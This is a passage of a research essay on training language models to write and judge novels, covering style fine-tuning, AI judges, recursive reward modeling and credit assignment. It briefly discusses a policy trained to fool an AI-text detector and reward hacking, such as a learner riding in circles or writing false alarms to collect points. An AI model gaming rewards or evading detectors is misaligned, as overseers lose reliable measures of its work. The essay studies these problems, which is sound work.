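Fine-tuning went badly for Gurung and Lapata and in the POLARIS experiments. It went much better in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which used a larger model, short excerpts and one author at a time. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250–650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into that author's prose.

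Writers from leading American MFA programmes competed with these models. For each author, three writers each wrote up to 450 words in the author's style, for $75 apiece. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed description of the passage's content. Readers compared each human excerpt with the AI one without knowing which was which. The table also includes the models that were only prompted, which covered 50 authors.

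| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share preferring AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share preferring AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA-trained, better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

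The odds ratios make the differences look larger than they are. Each divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 1.87 means that MFA-trained readers chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, rather than almost twice as often as the human one. (I calculated the shares for prompted AI from the odds ratios.) Still, 58% against trained writers is a strong result for a model that cost a median of $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words. Imitations weren't noticeably better for authors with more published text.

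The models do not appear to have succeeded by copying sentences. The researchers kept the passages that the writers had to emulate out of the training data, and found no verbatim copying from the books in the output. Word overlap with the original passages was between 0.16 and 0.23 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1.

But the real author had already decided what would happen in every passage. The human writers had the same help, so the comparison was fair, but it tested prose rather than invention. It also asked people to imitate someone else, which may not bring out their best work. The researchers argue that the task still required original choices of words, voice and framing, and that an excerpt isolates qualities a writer must sustain throughout a book. That is reasonable for style, but the comparison is little evidence of whether the same model could decide what should happen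 over 300 pages.

Gurung and Lapata instead trained only the planner and left the model that wrote the prose unchanged. The synopsis of each chapter still came from a finished novel. A developer could pair the trained planner with a model fine-tuned to write the prose, but a person or another system would still have to devise the story.

The fine-tuning study also tested a human-or-machine classifier, the commercial detector Pangram, which flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among the prompted excerpts, MFA-trained readers disliked those with higher detector scores, partly because they contained more clichés. After fine-tuning, that relationship largely disappeared. A policy rewarded for fooling this detector might therefore improve at first, but once it reached the level of the fine-tuned models, it would get almost the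 same score for everything it wrote, good or bad. General readers didn't mind detectable prose, so the detector would be a poor guide to their taste from the start.

### Would an original novel lose out?

One objection to all these methods is that they reward resemblance to existing books, whereas a great novel may matter because it is unlike them. The objection is stronger for some methods than for others.

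If the author's next chapter takes a strange turn, Gurung and Lapata's method gives a higher reward to a plan that anticipates it than to a conventional one. But a plan for a better chapter gets no reward if it makes the author's chapter harder to predict. Over a thousand chapters, the policy will tend to learn the kinds of development that are common in its training books.

A human-or-machine classifier can penalize originality more directly. Suppose a policy starts writing one in 100 of its novels entirely as footnotes, while human authors do this in one in 10,000. If the classifier uses only the form, its best estimate of the probability that a person wrote a given footnote novel is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01), or about 1%, compared with about 50% for an ordinary novel. Training will then make footnote novels rarer, however good they are, until the policy writes them no more often than people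 do.

Language models may be so conventional that imitating published books makes their writing less conventional. Human novelists learn from earlier books too, and fine-tuning on an author's works reduced the clichés that put off trained readers. Gurung and Lapata's judges also preferred chapters written from trained plans for creativity, by 13 to 3 over chapters written without a plan and by 12 to 5 over chapters written from untrained plans. With a three-billion-parameter model, however, they preferred the chapters from untrained plans by 8 to 5. The judges were asked about engaging characters, themes and imagery and the absence of cliché, so a chapter could do well without doing anything new.

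These results suggest that existing books can help a policy move away from stock AI prose. They don't show how a classifier would score a novel that broke with the books in its training set. One test would be to train a classifier only on novels published before 1851 and compare its scores for *Moby-Dick* and the ordinary fiction of that year. The underlying language model would also need to be trained only on text from before 1851, because the training data of current models almost certainly includes *Moby-Dick* and a century of praise for it.

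## Can a judgment of a whole book be built from judgments of its parts?

The reward models and AI judges described so far work on texts about as long as a scene or a short story. If a developer could cut a novel into pieces of that length, have each piece judged and combine the results, nobody would need to spend 6.7 hours on the book. Researchers have tried this for summaries of novels and, more recently, for novels themselves.

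### How assistants could help a person judge an unread novel

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses writing a fantasy novel as an example of a task that takes too much work to score directly. In the example, AI assistants would summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. A person would use their reports to score the novel.

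Each report covers one aspect of the book and is far shorter than a novel, so it is easier to produce, and Leike and colleagues think most educated people could write one. A developer can therefore train the assistants first. The general method is called recursive reward modeling, and for a novel it might go like this:

1. People judge a system on a task they can check unaided, such as summarising a chapter. A reward model learns from their judgments, and the system trains against it.
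2. That system helps people to judge a second one on a harder task, such as describing how a character changes over a whole book. These assisted judgments train a second reward model.
3. The second system helps people to judge a third, and so on, until the task is to write the novel.

The method depends on judging being easier than producing. Motwani and colleagues assumed the same when they used a frozen copy of a model to judge its later stories. This isn't true of every task, since checking a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as giving one. AI-written novels take longer to judge than to write, and the assistants are meant to reduce the time spent judging.

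Leike and colleagues point out two weaknesses. First, the list of aspects has to be complete. If no assistant reports on humour, the policy isn't penalised for writing a humourless book, and it might score higher for doing so if jokes cause errors in the assistant that follows the plot. They suggest having one system propose the list and another look for omissions. Second, errors may accumulate, because a flawed assistant leads people to flawed judgments, which then train the next assistant. They leave open whether later stages would dampen or amplify such errors.

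Errors can also survive when a program combines many separate judgments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about safety assessments that rest on several pieces of AI-generated research. Anyone who treats related errors as independent will be too confident in the total. The same arithmetic applies to chapters. Suppose an AI judge scores 30 chapters of a novel, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose it also has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point that is the same for every chapter of a given book, perhaps because it overrates the author's ornate style. The error of the average is then

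√(1² + 2²/30) = 1.06

If all the errors were independent, the figure would be √(5/30) = 0.41. A longer book would not help much, because the shared error never averages out.

Tests of assisted judging have had mixed results. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out mistakes in other models' work, made individual people better judges, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. A person judging a novel they haven't read is in that position, so debate may be worth trying. But a debater who claims that chapter 12 is tedious can only prove it by quoting, and a quotation short enough to read quickly won't show the tedium.

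### Summarising a book from the bottom up

Leike also worked on the first large test of these ideas on books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries of about 10 to 13 neighbouring passages, and the model summarised those. This continued until one summary covered the whole book, forming a tree with the original text at the bottom. Each step shortened the text by a factor of roughly 5 to 10. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave some context from earlier in the book.

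People wrote example summaries at individual points in the tree for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries to train a reward model. They judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it, either a passage from the book or a set of shorter summaries, so they never had to read the whole book. No reward passed from one point in the tree to another.

The researchers estimated that having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. If judging quality allowed the same saving, 6.7 hours of reading would shrink to about 8 minutes, and the 400,000 hours needed to train a reward model for novels would fall to 8,000, a year's work for four people.

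To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, and human summaries sometimes got these scores too. Wu and colleagues describe this as matching human quality for about 5% of books. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, because errors from every level ended up in the final version.

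Details can disappear quickly in such a tree. If an important detail has a 90% chance of surviving each of four rounds of summarising, it has a 66% chance of reaching the top. If a reader needs three such details to understand the ending, and they survive independently, all three arrive only 28% of the time. A person who doubts a statement in the summary can trace it down the tree to the original passage, but can't do this for a detail that was left out. AI checkers may also miss mistakes. *LongNovel* (2026) tested freely available models with up to 32 billion parameters on summaries of novel texts between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long, and found them poor at detecting false statements. Larger models might do better.

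A summary of a novel can be checked for accuracy against the text, but the novel's quality can't be settled that way. An accurate plot summary of *Anna Karenina* could also describe a dull novel about an unhappy affair. If assistants report only the plot, the person judging the whole book from their reports can't tell the two novels apart.

Even for summaries, some of the meaning could not be found in individual passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with clues in mystery novels, which look unimportant until the solution, and with love or resentment that builds through details too small to appear in any chapter's summary.

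### Four ways for a machine to judge a novel

Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, tested whether AI judges could predict readers' opinions of real novels. Their collection, LongStoryEval, contains 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, averaging 121,000 tokens. It includes each novel's average rating on the book review site Goodreads and a total of 340,000 reviews. The models they tested had finished training before the books came out. Yang and Jin derived eight criteria from the reviews: plot, characters, writing, themes, world-building, emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations.

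They kept 150 novels for testing and compared four ways of judging them:

- In one pass, the judge reads the whole book and then scores it.
- Chapter by chapter, the judge scores each chapter with a summary of the earlier plot to hand, and a program averages the scores.
- In a running judgment, the judge revises its review and scores after every chapter.
- From a summary, the judge sees only an account of the plot, an analysis of the characters and a few paragraphs of the original prose.

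They measured success with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of books that the judge orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Without ties, the share ordered correctly is (1 + tau) / 2.

| Way of judging | GPT-4o: tau | GPT-4o: pairs in the right order | DeepSeek-v2.5: tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 53% | 0.048 |
| Chapter by chapter | 0.152 | 58% | 0.151 |
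| Running judgment | 0.109 | 55% | 0.116 |
| From a summary | 0.134 | 57% | 0.144 |

These results are poor, and most of the differences between them are too small to mean much. If a judge's scores were unrelated to the ratings, its tau over 150 books would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.055. The one-pass results are therefore consistent with guessing, and accuracy alone gives no good reason to prefer chapters to summaries. Summaries take less computation, since the judge can reuse one summary for several scorings. Yang and Jin had to average five runs for GPT-4o because its scores changed from run to run.

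The one-pass judges often wrote generic reviews that missed what was particular to the book. The running judges gave too much weight to their early assessments. If a judge rated the opening highly, serious problems in later chapters hardly lowered its rating, and a bad first impression also lasted. Training a policy against such a judge would reward good first chapters far more than a good ending.

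Yang and Jin then trained their own judge, NovelCritique, from a model with eight billion parameters, using about 176,000 reviews of the other 450 novels. It works from summaries. Its tau was 0.277, so it put about 64% of pairs in the right order. The gap between 0.277 and GPT-4o's best result is probably not luck, although 150 books are too few to rule that out. For one fantasy novel that Goodreads readers rated only 2.9 out of 5, NovelCritique's review listed a slow pace, confusing changes of perspective and a contrived car accident as faults. The general models' reviews tended to focus on a book's strengths, and became too critical when the researchers also asked for drawbacks.

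Before training NovelCritique, Yang and Jin made two corrections to the data. They made the first because people with moderate opinions are less likely to write reviews. On average, there were 31 reviews for every 100 one-star ratings but 17 for every 100 three-star ratings. If 1,000 readers give a book three stars and 100 give it one, they write 170 and 31 reviews at those rates, so one-star readers account for 9% of the ratings but 15% of the reviews. Discarding 14 of the one-star reviews brings their share of the reviews down to 9%.

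The second correction allows for strict and generous raters. It replaces a reader's rating S with

S′ = (S − μ_u) / σ_u × σ_plat + μ_plat

where μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation of that reader's ratings, and μ_plat and σ_plat are those of the whole site. Suppose the site's mean is 3.9 and its standard deviation 0.9. Four stars from a strict reader, with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, become 4.8. Four stars from a generous reader, with a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, become 2.8. The same rating is high praise from one reader and a complaint from the other.

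Neither correction accounts for readers choosing their own books. The fifth volume of a fantasy series gets its ratings mostly from people who enjoyed the first four, so a high average may reflect its readers' tastes more than the quality of the writing. NovelCritique is given each book's title, genres and premise, and it may have learned which kinds of book get high averages. That would help it predict Goodreads ratings but not compare the rollouts in a GRPO group, which probably belong to the same genre. Testing a version given only the title, genres and premise would show how much of the 64% comes from knowing the kind of book.

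Training on ratings may also help less reliably than this result suggests. In a 2025 study, Deering and Penn found no advantage in fine-tuning a model on human ratings of stories. Liu and colleagues discuss that study alongside NovelCritique in their survey of narrative methods.

### What newer models might change

The general models in Yang and Jin's comparison date from 2024, and the one-pass result is the most likely to be out of date. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models questions about full-length novels, which averaged more than 250,000 tokens in English. Giving a model the entire book could work much better than having it search for relevant passages. Most of the models still struggled with texts this long, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. A model that can keep track of a whole novel should at least write a less generic review, though answering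 questions about a plot is very different from judging how well the plot works.

More recent projects have used AI judges on long stories without repeating Yang and Jin's test. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a story-writing system, applies Yang and Jin's eight criteria to new AI-written stories. It compares systems by the judge's standards without checking the judge's assessments against those of readers.

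*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares an AI judge's scores with human scores for 15 complete AI-written stories. The judge's score for each story combined its scores for 14 chapters and for the finished piece. The correlation with human scores was 0.55 overall and 0.38 for style and creativity. With only 15 stories, the true overall correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.83. The stories also came from three different writing systems, so the judge may have been picking out the better system rather than the better story.

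*From Personas to Plot* (2026) used AI evaluators to mark stories of 20 and 100 pages at the story, chapter and sentence levels. The researchers checked a sample of the comments and scores and generally found the evaluators' reasoning sound. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because it is easier to agree with a judgment after reading the argument for it than to reach the same judgment independently. A person judging a novel from assistants' reports would also be tempted to accept the judgments in them.

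### When the same readers judged the parts and the whole

These comparisons all leave open whether people's own judgments of parts add up to their judgments of the whole. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, collected both kinds of judgment from the same readers. They used the first 8,000 or so words of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, and compared the published English translations with AI ones. Fifteen keen readers each covered two books. For each book, they read both versions of the opening straight through, then said which they would rather continue. After a day's break, they compared the same two versions side by side in chunks of about 300 words.

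Readers preferred the human translation at similar rates in comparisons of whole openings (19 of 30, or 63%) and of chunks (522 of 772, or 68%). But two readers of the same book chose the same version of a chunk 63.7% of the time, and the same version of the whole opening in only 6 of 15 books. Fifteen books is a small sample, and six agreements is about what chance would produce. Readers probably notice the same clumsy sentences but differ on how much those sentences spoil the experience, an explanation Ferstler and colleagues also favour.

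Judgments of parts are attractive as training data because they are quicker to collect and more consistent. But that consistency is also a reason to distrust them, since some of it may come from leaving out a question that readers answer differently. In a small additional test, one person read two French translations of a Japanese novel's opening and preferred the AI version as a whole, then chose the human version in 17 of 22 chunks. Adding up the chunks would have reversed the reader's first verdict. The reader may have changed their mind after a closer look, or comparing the versions side by side may have made small flaws seem more important than they had when reading the story straight through.

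Ferstler and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, score the chunks using a set of questions designed for literary translation. It gave the AI versions higher scores on average, and its tau with the readers' preferences was −0.124, slightly worse than guessing. These were translations, so the result may not hold for original novels, and a judge with different instructions might have done better.

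People may agree even less when the books are longer and less accomplished. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), annotators answered questions about five passages from each of ten AI-generated books, and then about each book as a whole. The books averaged 49,000 words. The annotators' agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of the task and the difficulty of following a long narrative.

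### Qualities that no part contains

Some qualities of a book depend on how its parts relate, and a judge can look for them by comparing parts. Contradictions are the easiest case. If a character has blue eyes in chapter 2 and brown eyes in chapter 20, neither chapter is wrong by itself. *MUSE* reports such errors per 10,000 words, so a 100,000-word novel with 12 of them scores 1.2. A judge could search for them by reading the chapters two at a time. If that novel has 30 chapters, there are 435 pairs, or 2.9 million words, which would take a person about 190 hours to read but is manageable for a machine.

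A book is harder to judge from its parts when its ending changes the meaning of its opening. Elkins (2026) argues in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* that events in fiction should feel surprising when they happen and inevitable afterwards, and that later events often give earlier details a new significance. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already planted clues in Wickham's evasiveness. A judge that scores each chapter before reading the next can't credit Austen for those clues, because they still look like ordinary conversation. It has to go back to the early chapters once it knows the ending.

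A developer could therefore divide the judging by what each judge knows, instead of by chapter. One judge would read the opening without the ending and say what it expected to happen. Another would read the opening knowing the ending and check whether the clues were there. Researchers have built tools that come close to doing each job. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension at each sentence by how unpredictable the ending is. Stories from leading language models had the lowest tension of any collection tested, even when judges using rubrics rated them above professional fiction. In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used BookSum, a collection of book summaries, to extract sets of an early hint, the event that makes it matter, and the payoff. They used these sets to make a model's stories pay off their early hints, but a judge could use the same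 structure to look for hints that a novel never pays off.

Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. A murderer picked at random from the cast is unpredictable, and a gun that appears in chapter 1 and goes off in chapter 30 is a payoff even if everyone expected it. A good twist has to satisfy both measures at once. Current models may also miss links that run across a whole book. Elkins cites results from NoCha, a test of claims about novels, in which models averaged 59.8% accuracy when a single sentence could settle a claim and 41.6% when it took evidence from the entire book. NoCha dates from 2024, so these averages may understate what the best models can now do. Liu and colleagues report more encouraging work in which a judge first mapped which events in a story caused which others. This raised its correlation with human ratings by 3.6% to 16.6% in relative terms.

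Averaging chapter scores can favour the worse book when a slow chapter makes a later one better, even if the judge understands both chapters perfectly. Suppose a ten-chapter novel spends chapter 4 on two brothers mending a boat, and this makes the death of one brother in chapter 9 devastating. The judge gives chapter 4 a score of 4, chapter 9 a score of 9 and the other eight chapters 7 each, for an average of 6.9. In another draft, a car chase replaces the boat and gets 7, but the death has less force and also gets 7. The average is now 7.0, so GRPO would favour the car chase, even though it makes the book worse and the judge's score for chapter 9 fully reflects the loss.

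The mistake is giving every chapter equal weight, when a reader may remember the death for years and forget the chase within a week. A developer could learn the weights from readers' ratings of whole books, but eight criteria in each of 30 chapters would make 240 weights, and LongStoryEval has only 450 novels for training. The weights would also differ between books, because a slow chapter that leads to nothing should count heavily against a thriller. And a judge that sees only a summary of the earlier plot may miss any loss in chapter 9, since both summaries could describe the brothers as close.

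To tell whether a voice is sustained over 400 pages, a judge has to decide how much of the text to sample. Yang and Jin's summary judges saw only a few paragraphs of prose, which can mislead if the quality is uneven. In Ferstler and colleagues' study, readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 41.7% of the AI chunks and 11.9% of the human ones. Someone who picked three AI chunks at random would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing none of those heavily marked chunks. Reading more excerpts lowers that chance, and comparing page 10 with page 390 would show whether the narrator still sounds like the same person.

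Judging more excerpts from a novel doesn't show whether its voice becomes tiresome. A whole novel in the voice of the POLARIS hacker, with his firewalls and data packets, might be unbearable by page 200, yet a reader who opened it there for the first time could find the page funny. An AI judge can process all 400 pages and count the references to firewalls, but to learn when people get tired of them, it needs some evidence from readers who started at page 1.

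## How can one score at the end improve choices made throughout a book?

A 100,000-word novel contains about 130,000 tokens, each chosen by the model. A single score for the whole book, even a trustworthy one, doesn't show which of those choices made it better or worse. Working this out is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. They deal mostly with reasoning and with agents that act over many steps, but the same problem arises in fiction.

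In chapter 2 of a hypothetical 30-chapter detective novel, a housekeeper explains at length how she winds the clocks. This makes the chapter duller and lowers the book's score by one point, but it prepares for chapter 30, where a stopped clock exposes the murderer, and makes the ending three points better. The book scores 62 with the clue and 60 without it, so training should make the clue more likely.

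### Why every choice gets the same push

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. In the basic update behind GRPO, training moves the model's internal numbers in the direction

A × Σ ∇ ln p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where ∇ ln p is the change that would make one token more likely and A is the advantage of the book. A stands outside the sum, so every token gets a push in the same direction. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter texts.

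Suppose a group contains two novels with the clue, scoring 58 and 66, and two without it, scoring 64 and 56. The advantages are −0.73 and +1.21 for the novels with the clue, and +0.73 and −1.21 for the others. The first novel, which was weak for other reasons, therefore leads training to make the clue less likely, while the second leads it to make the clue more likely. The combined effect of all four novels favours the clue only slightly, and with less luck it would have made the clue less likely.

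Longer books make this worse because the final score varies more. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats that score as the sum of the scores of T segments. The variance of the total is T times that of one segment if the segment scores vary independently, and T² times if they all rise and fall together.

Given enough books, a system learning from final scores will keep the clue in the detective novel. If each chapter's contribution to the score varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total for 30 chapters has a variance of 30 × 4 = 120. With the clue in half the books, about 480 books are needed for its two-point benefit to be twice the standard error of the comparison. Ten-chapter books would reduce that number to 160, while 30 chapters whose contributions rose and fell together would raise it to 14,400. The same 480 books also provide evidence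 about every other choice, so each choice doesn't need its own set. But at 6.7 hours per book, reading them all once would take about 3,200 hours.

### Predicting the final score from an unfinished draft

A value function estimates the average final score a policy will get if it continues from a given draft. The advantage of a chapter is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. Suppose the policy plants the clue in chapter 2 half the time and always uses it later if it does. The value is 61 before the chapter, then rises to 62 if the chapter contains the clue and falls to 60 if not, so the clue gets credit 28 chapters before the murderer is exposed.

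This is different from asking how good the draft is so far. An AI judge that reads only the first two chapters would probably give them a lower score because of the dull passage. Using that score as the value would lead the system to remove the clue.

The value of planting a clue also depends on whether the policy uses it later. If the policy does so with probability p, planting the clue changes the expected score by 3p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one third. A policy that uses fewer than a third of its clues will therefore learn to stop planting them, even with a perfect value function, and will then get no practice at using them.

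The older method that GRPO simplified trains a second network as its value function. *VinePPO* (2024) found that this network's predictions were biased on maths problems. For novels, the network would also have very little to learn from, because thirty unfinished drafts of one book give it thirty examples that all share one final score.

### Trying several continuations of one draft

*VinePPO* replaces the network with branching. The policy finishes the same unfinished text several times, and the average final score serves as an estimate of the unfinished text's value. *TreeAdv* (2026) also assigns credit by comparing continuations that share a beginning. It raised accuracy and shortened the answers, but mainly on maths.

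For the detective novel, the policy could write many continuations from the end of chapter 1. Those with the clue would score 62 on average and those without it 60, so this comparison favors keeping the clue as long as the policy usually resolves it later. Zhang proves that such comparisons correctly measure the effect of a choice if every branch starts from the same state and uses the same later policy and scoring. If a writing system keeps private notes on the plot, each branch must therefore start from the same notes as well as the same text.

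Branching helps much less with early choices than with late ones. If every branch starts after chapter 1, the other 29 chapters still vary, and detecting a two-point benefit takes about 464 books, compared with 480 without branching. For an equally valuable choice in chapter 29, only two chapters vary, and about 32 branches are enough.

Branching also saves more writing than reading. According to *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a branch from a random point takes about half as much generation as a complete rollout. Two books with six branches each therefore give 14 finished books for about as much writing as eight separate ones. But a new reader needs the shared beginning to judge the ending, so scoring all 14 takes 94 hours, compared with 54 for eight books written separately.

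*LongDPO* (2025) used tree search to collect preference pairs for individual steps in long writing. Its trees were up to four steps deep, with four candidates at each step. These pairs give more detailed feedback than comparisons of finished texts, but four steps cover much less text than separates a clue from the ending of a book.

### Scoring each chapter

A developer can have an AI judge score every chapter instead of working out each chapter's share of the final score. Xu and colleagues tested this on reports. At each step, the model they were training wrote eight versions of the next segment from the same draft. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each version on how well it followed the outline, fitted the earlier text and addressed the question, and GRPO compared the eight versions' average scores.

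On DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 35.85 before training, 36.03 after training with one score per report and 38.84 after training with segment scores. Human annotators ranked reports from the three versions from best (1) to worst (3), and the average ranks, in the same order, were 2.72, 2.41 and 1.84. The human ranking is the more convincing result because the same Gemini model gave both the rewards and the test scores.

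Part of the gain came from giving each segment its own score. With an eight-billion-parameter model, one overall score led to a result of 33.42. Giving every segment the total of the segment scores led to 34.16, while giving each segment only its own score led to 35.61. In a separate comparison, dividing the text into smaller segments raised the result from 34.26 with two segments to 36.95 with six, but the result fell to 33.58 with ten.

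This method would train a model to leave the clue out of the detective novel. Xu and colleagues write the reward behind segment t's update as r_t + R_−t, where r_t is that segment's score and R_−t is the sum of the other segments' scores. They call R_−t interference and drop it. For chapter 2, the ending's extra three points are part of R_−t, so the method ignores them. If two versions of chapter 2 score 6 with the clue and two score 7 without it, the versions with the clue get an advantage of −1 and those without it get +1, so training pushes consistently in the wrong direction.

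Scoring how well each segment fits the earlier text could reward chapter 30 for using a clue, but it wouldn't reward chapter 2 for planting it. This problem may be smaller for reports because their sections depend less on surprises in later ones.

A developer can keep all the later chapters' scores and drop only the earlier ones. Dropping those is safe because chapter 2 can't change chapter 1. Chapter 2 then gets −1 + 3 = +2 and the clue is kept, but most of the noise comes back. The goal has also changed from a good book to a high total of chapter scores, which can favour a worse book, as in the car chase example.

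In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) trained a fiction-writing system with a reward for each chapter. The system writes one chapter at a time and keeps a list of what each character is doing, what has happened and what the story has set up but not yet resolved, including planted clues. A clue stays on the list until the system marks it as resolved. A chapter received no reward if its length was more than 20% off target. Otherwise, half of its reward depended on how accurately the system updated the list, a quarter on consistency with earlier chapters and a quarter on writing quality.

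Researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 48 steps and tested it on 20 stories of about 10,000 words. Contradictions fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words, and writing quality rose from 4.80 to 5.20 out of 10. After 16 steps, both measures were slightly worse than at the start. AI judges produced these scores, and there was only one training run.

This reward also slightly discourages planting the clue, because the dull passage lowers chapter 2's quality score and a chapter without a clue can have an equally accurate list. But the list could raise p, the chance that the policy later uses what it planted. In a test that involved no training, removing the list raised the number of abandoned plot elements in 20,000-word stories from about 0.5 to 0.8 per story. In one model's 100,000-word stories, though, the full system and a system that kept a running summary both left about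 1.9 loose ends per story. Combining the list with a score for the finished book would give the policy a better chance of learning to plant clues than using either alone.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Extra rewards can lead a policy to collect them instead of doing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a system learning to ride a bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each loop. A policy that earns a point whenever tension rises, and loses none when tension falls, could likewise collect points by writing a false alarm into every chapter.

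Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The developer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every possible draft, and adds this reward for each step:

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 they count in full, and the extra rewards for a three-chapter book are

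[Φ(1) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + [Φ(3) − Φ(2)] = Φ(3) − Φ(0)

where Φ(n) is the potential after chapter n. Every intermediate term cancels. If all finished books have a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(0). This is the same for every book written from the same prompt, so it can't change which book scores highest.

Suppose Φ is the opinion of a judge that dislikes the dull passage and doesn't recognize the clue.

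| | With the clue | Without the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Potential before chapter 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Potential after chapter 2 | 59 | 60 |
| Extra reward for chapter 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Extra rewards for chapters 3–29 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra reward for chapter 30 | 0 − 59 = −59 | 0 − 60 = −60 |
| Final score | 62 | 60 |
| Total from chapter 2 onwards | +2 | 0 |

The penalty in chapter 2 comes back at the end, so the clue keeps its two-point lead even though the judge was wrong about it. The result depends on several conditions:

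- Φ depends only on the current state (the draft and any notes) and doesn't change during training.
- All finished books have the same potential.
- Training uses the same γ for the extra rewards as for the original ones.
- Each chapter gets credit for everything that follows it. If chapter 2 gets only its own −1, the clue disappears.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the developer knows more about the task.

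Keeping the best policy unchanged doesn't help if the original goal already favors leaving out the clue. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per chapter, three points at the end are worth only 3 × 0.95²⁸ = 0.71 points in chapter 2, less than the one point lost by including the clue. For a novel, γ should therefore be 1 or very close to it.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning methods, adding potential-based shaping rewards has the same effect as using the potential Φ as the initial estimate of the value function. A good potential speeds up learning and a bad one can slow it down, but neither changes which policy is best.

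The extra rewards would not help ordinary GRPO, because they add the same total to every book in a group and GRPO subtracts the group's mean. If each chapter instead gets only the rewards from that point onwards, its credit is the final score minus the potential of the draft before it. This removes some of the effect of luck in earlier chapters, but luck in later chapters still affects the credit, especially for a choice as early as chapter 2.

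### Scoring the plan first

A 1,000-word outline involves about a hundredth as many choices as the novel, and someone can read it in four minutes. It can also put the clue and its payoff on the same page, where a judge can connect them. A system rewarded for its outlines is therefore likely to keep the clue. It might keep too many clues, since a judge can't tell from an outline how tedious the housekeeper's speech will be.

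Gurung and Lapata's next-chapter reward applies to a plan for only one chapter at a time. In *OUTLINEFORGE*, Bao, He and Yang (2026) trained a policy to edit the outline of an entire scientific paper by adding, moving, deleting or rewriting parts. They report better long-range structure and more reliable citations, though a paper's outline doesn't have to hide anything from the reader, as a novel's might.

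There is only tentative evidence that better outlines lead to better prose. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) compared seven writing systems. The system with the best outlines also produced the highest-scoring finished texts on one scale (6.83), but it came second on another, 0.23 points behind a system labelled "naive".

Plans and chapter scores could work well together. If the outline requires the housekeeper to mention the clocks, a reward model that knows the outline, like the one in *Rewarding Creativity*, can penalize a continuation that omits this clue. The policy then has to make the speech more interesting without dropping the clue. Training would use a score for the whole outline or book to determine whether the clue belongs in the story, and chapter scores to improve how the policy writes it.

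Revision also shortens the gap between a choice and its reward. A novelist who thinks of the stopped clock while writing chapter 30 can go back and add it to chapter 2. When a policy does the same, the ending already exists, so a judge can compare the whole book before and after the change. *R2-Write* (2026) trained models to reflect on and revise their writing, and found that also rewarding the process improved results further. It didn't test this on novels.

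### Following a reader's changing response

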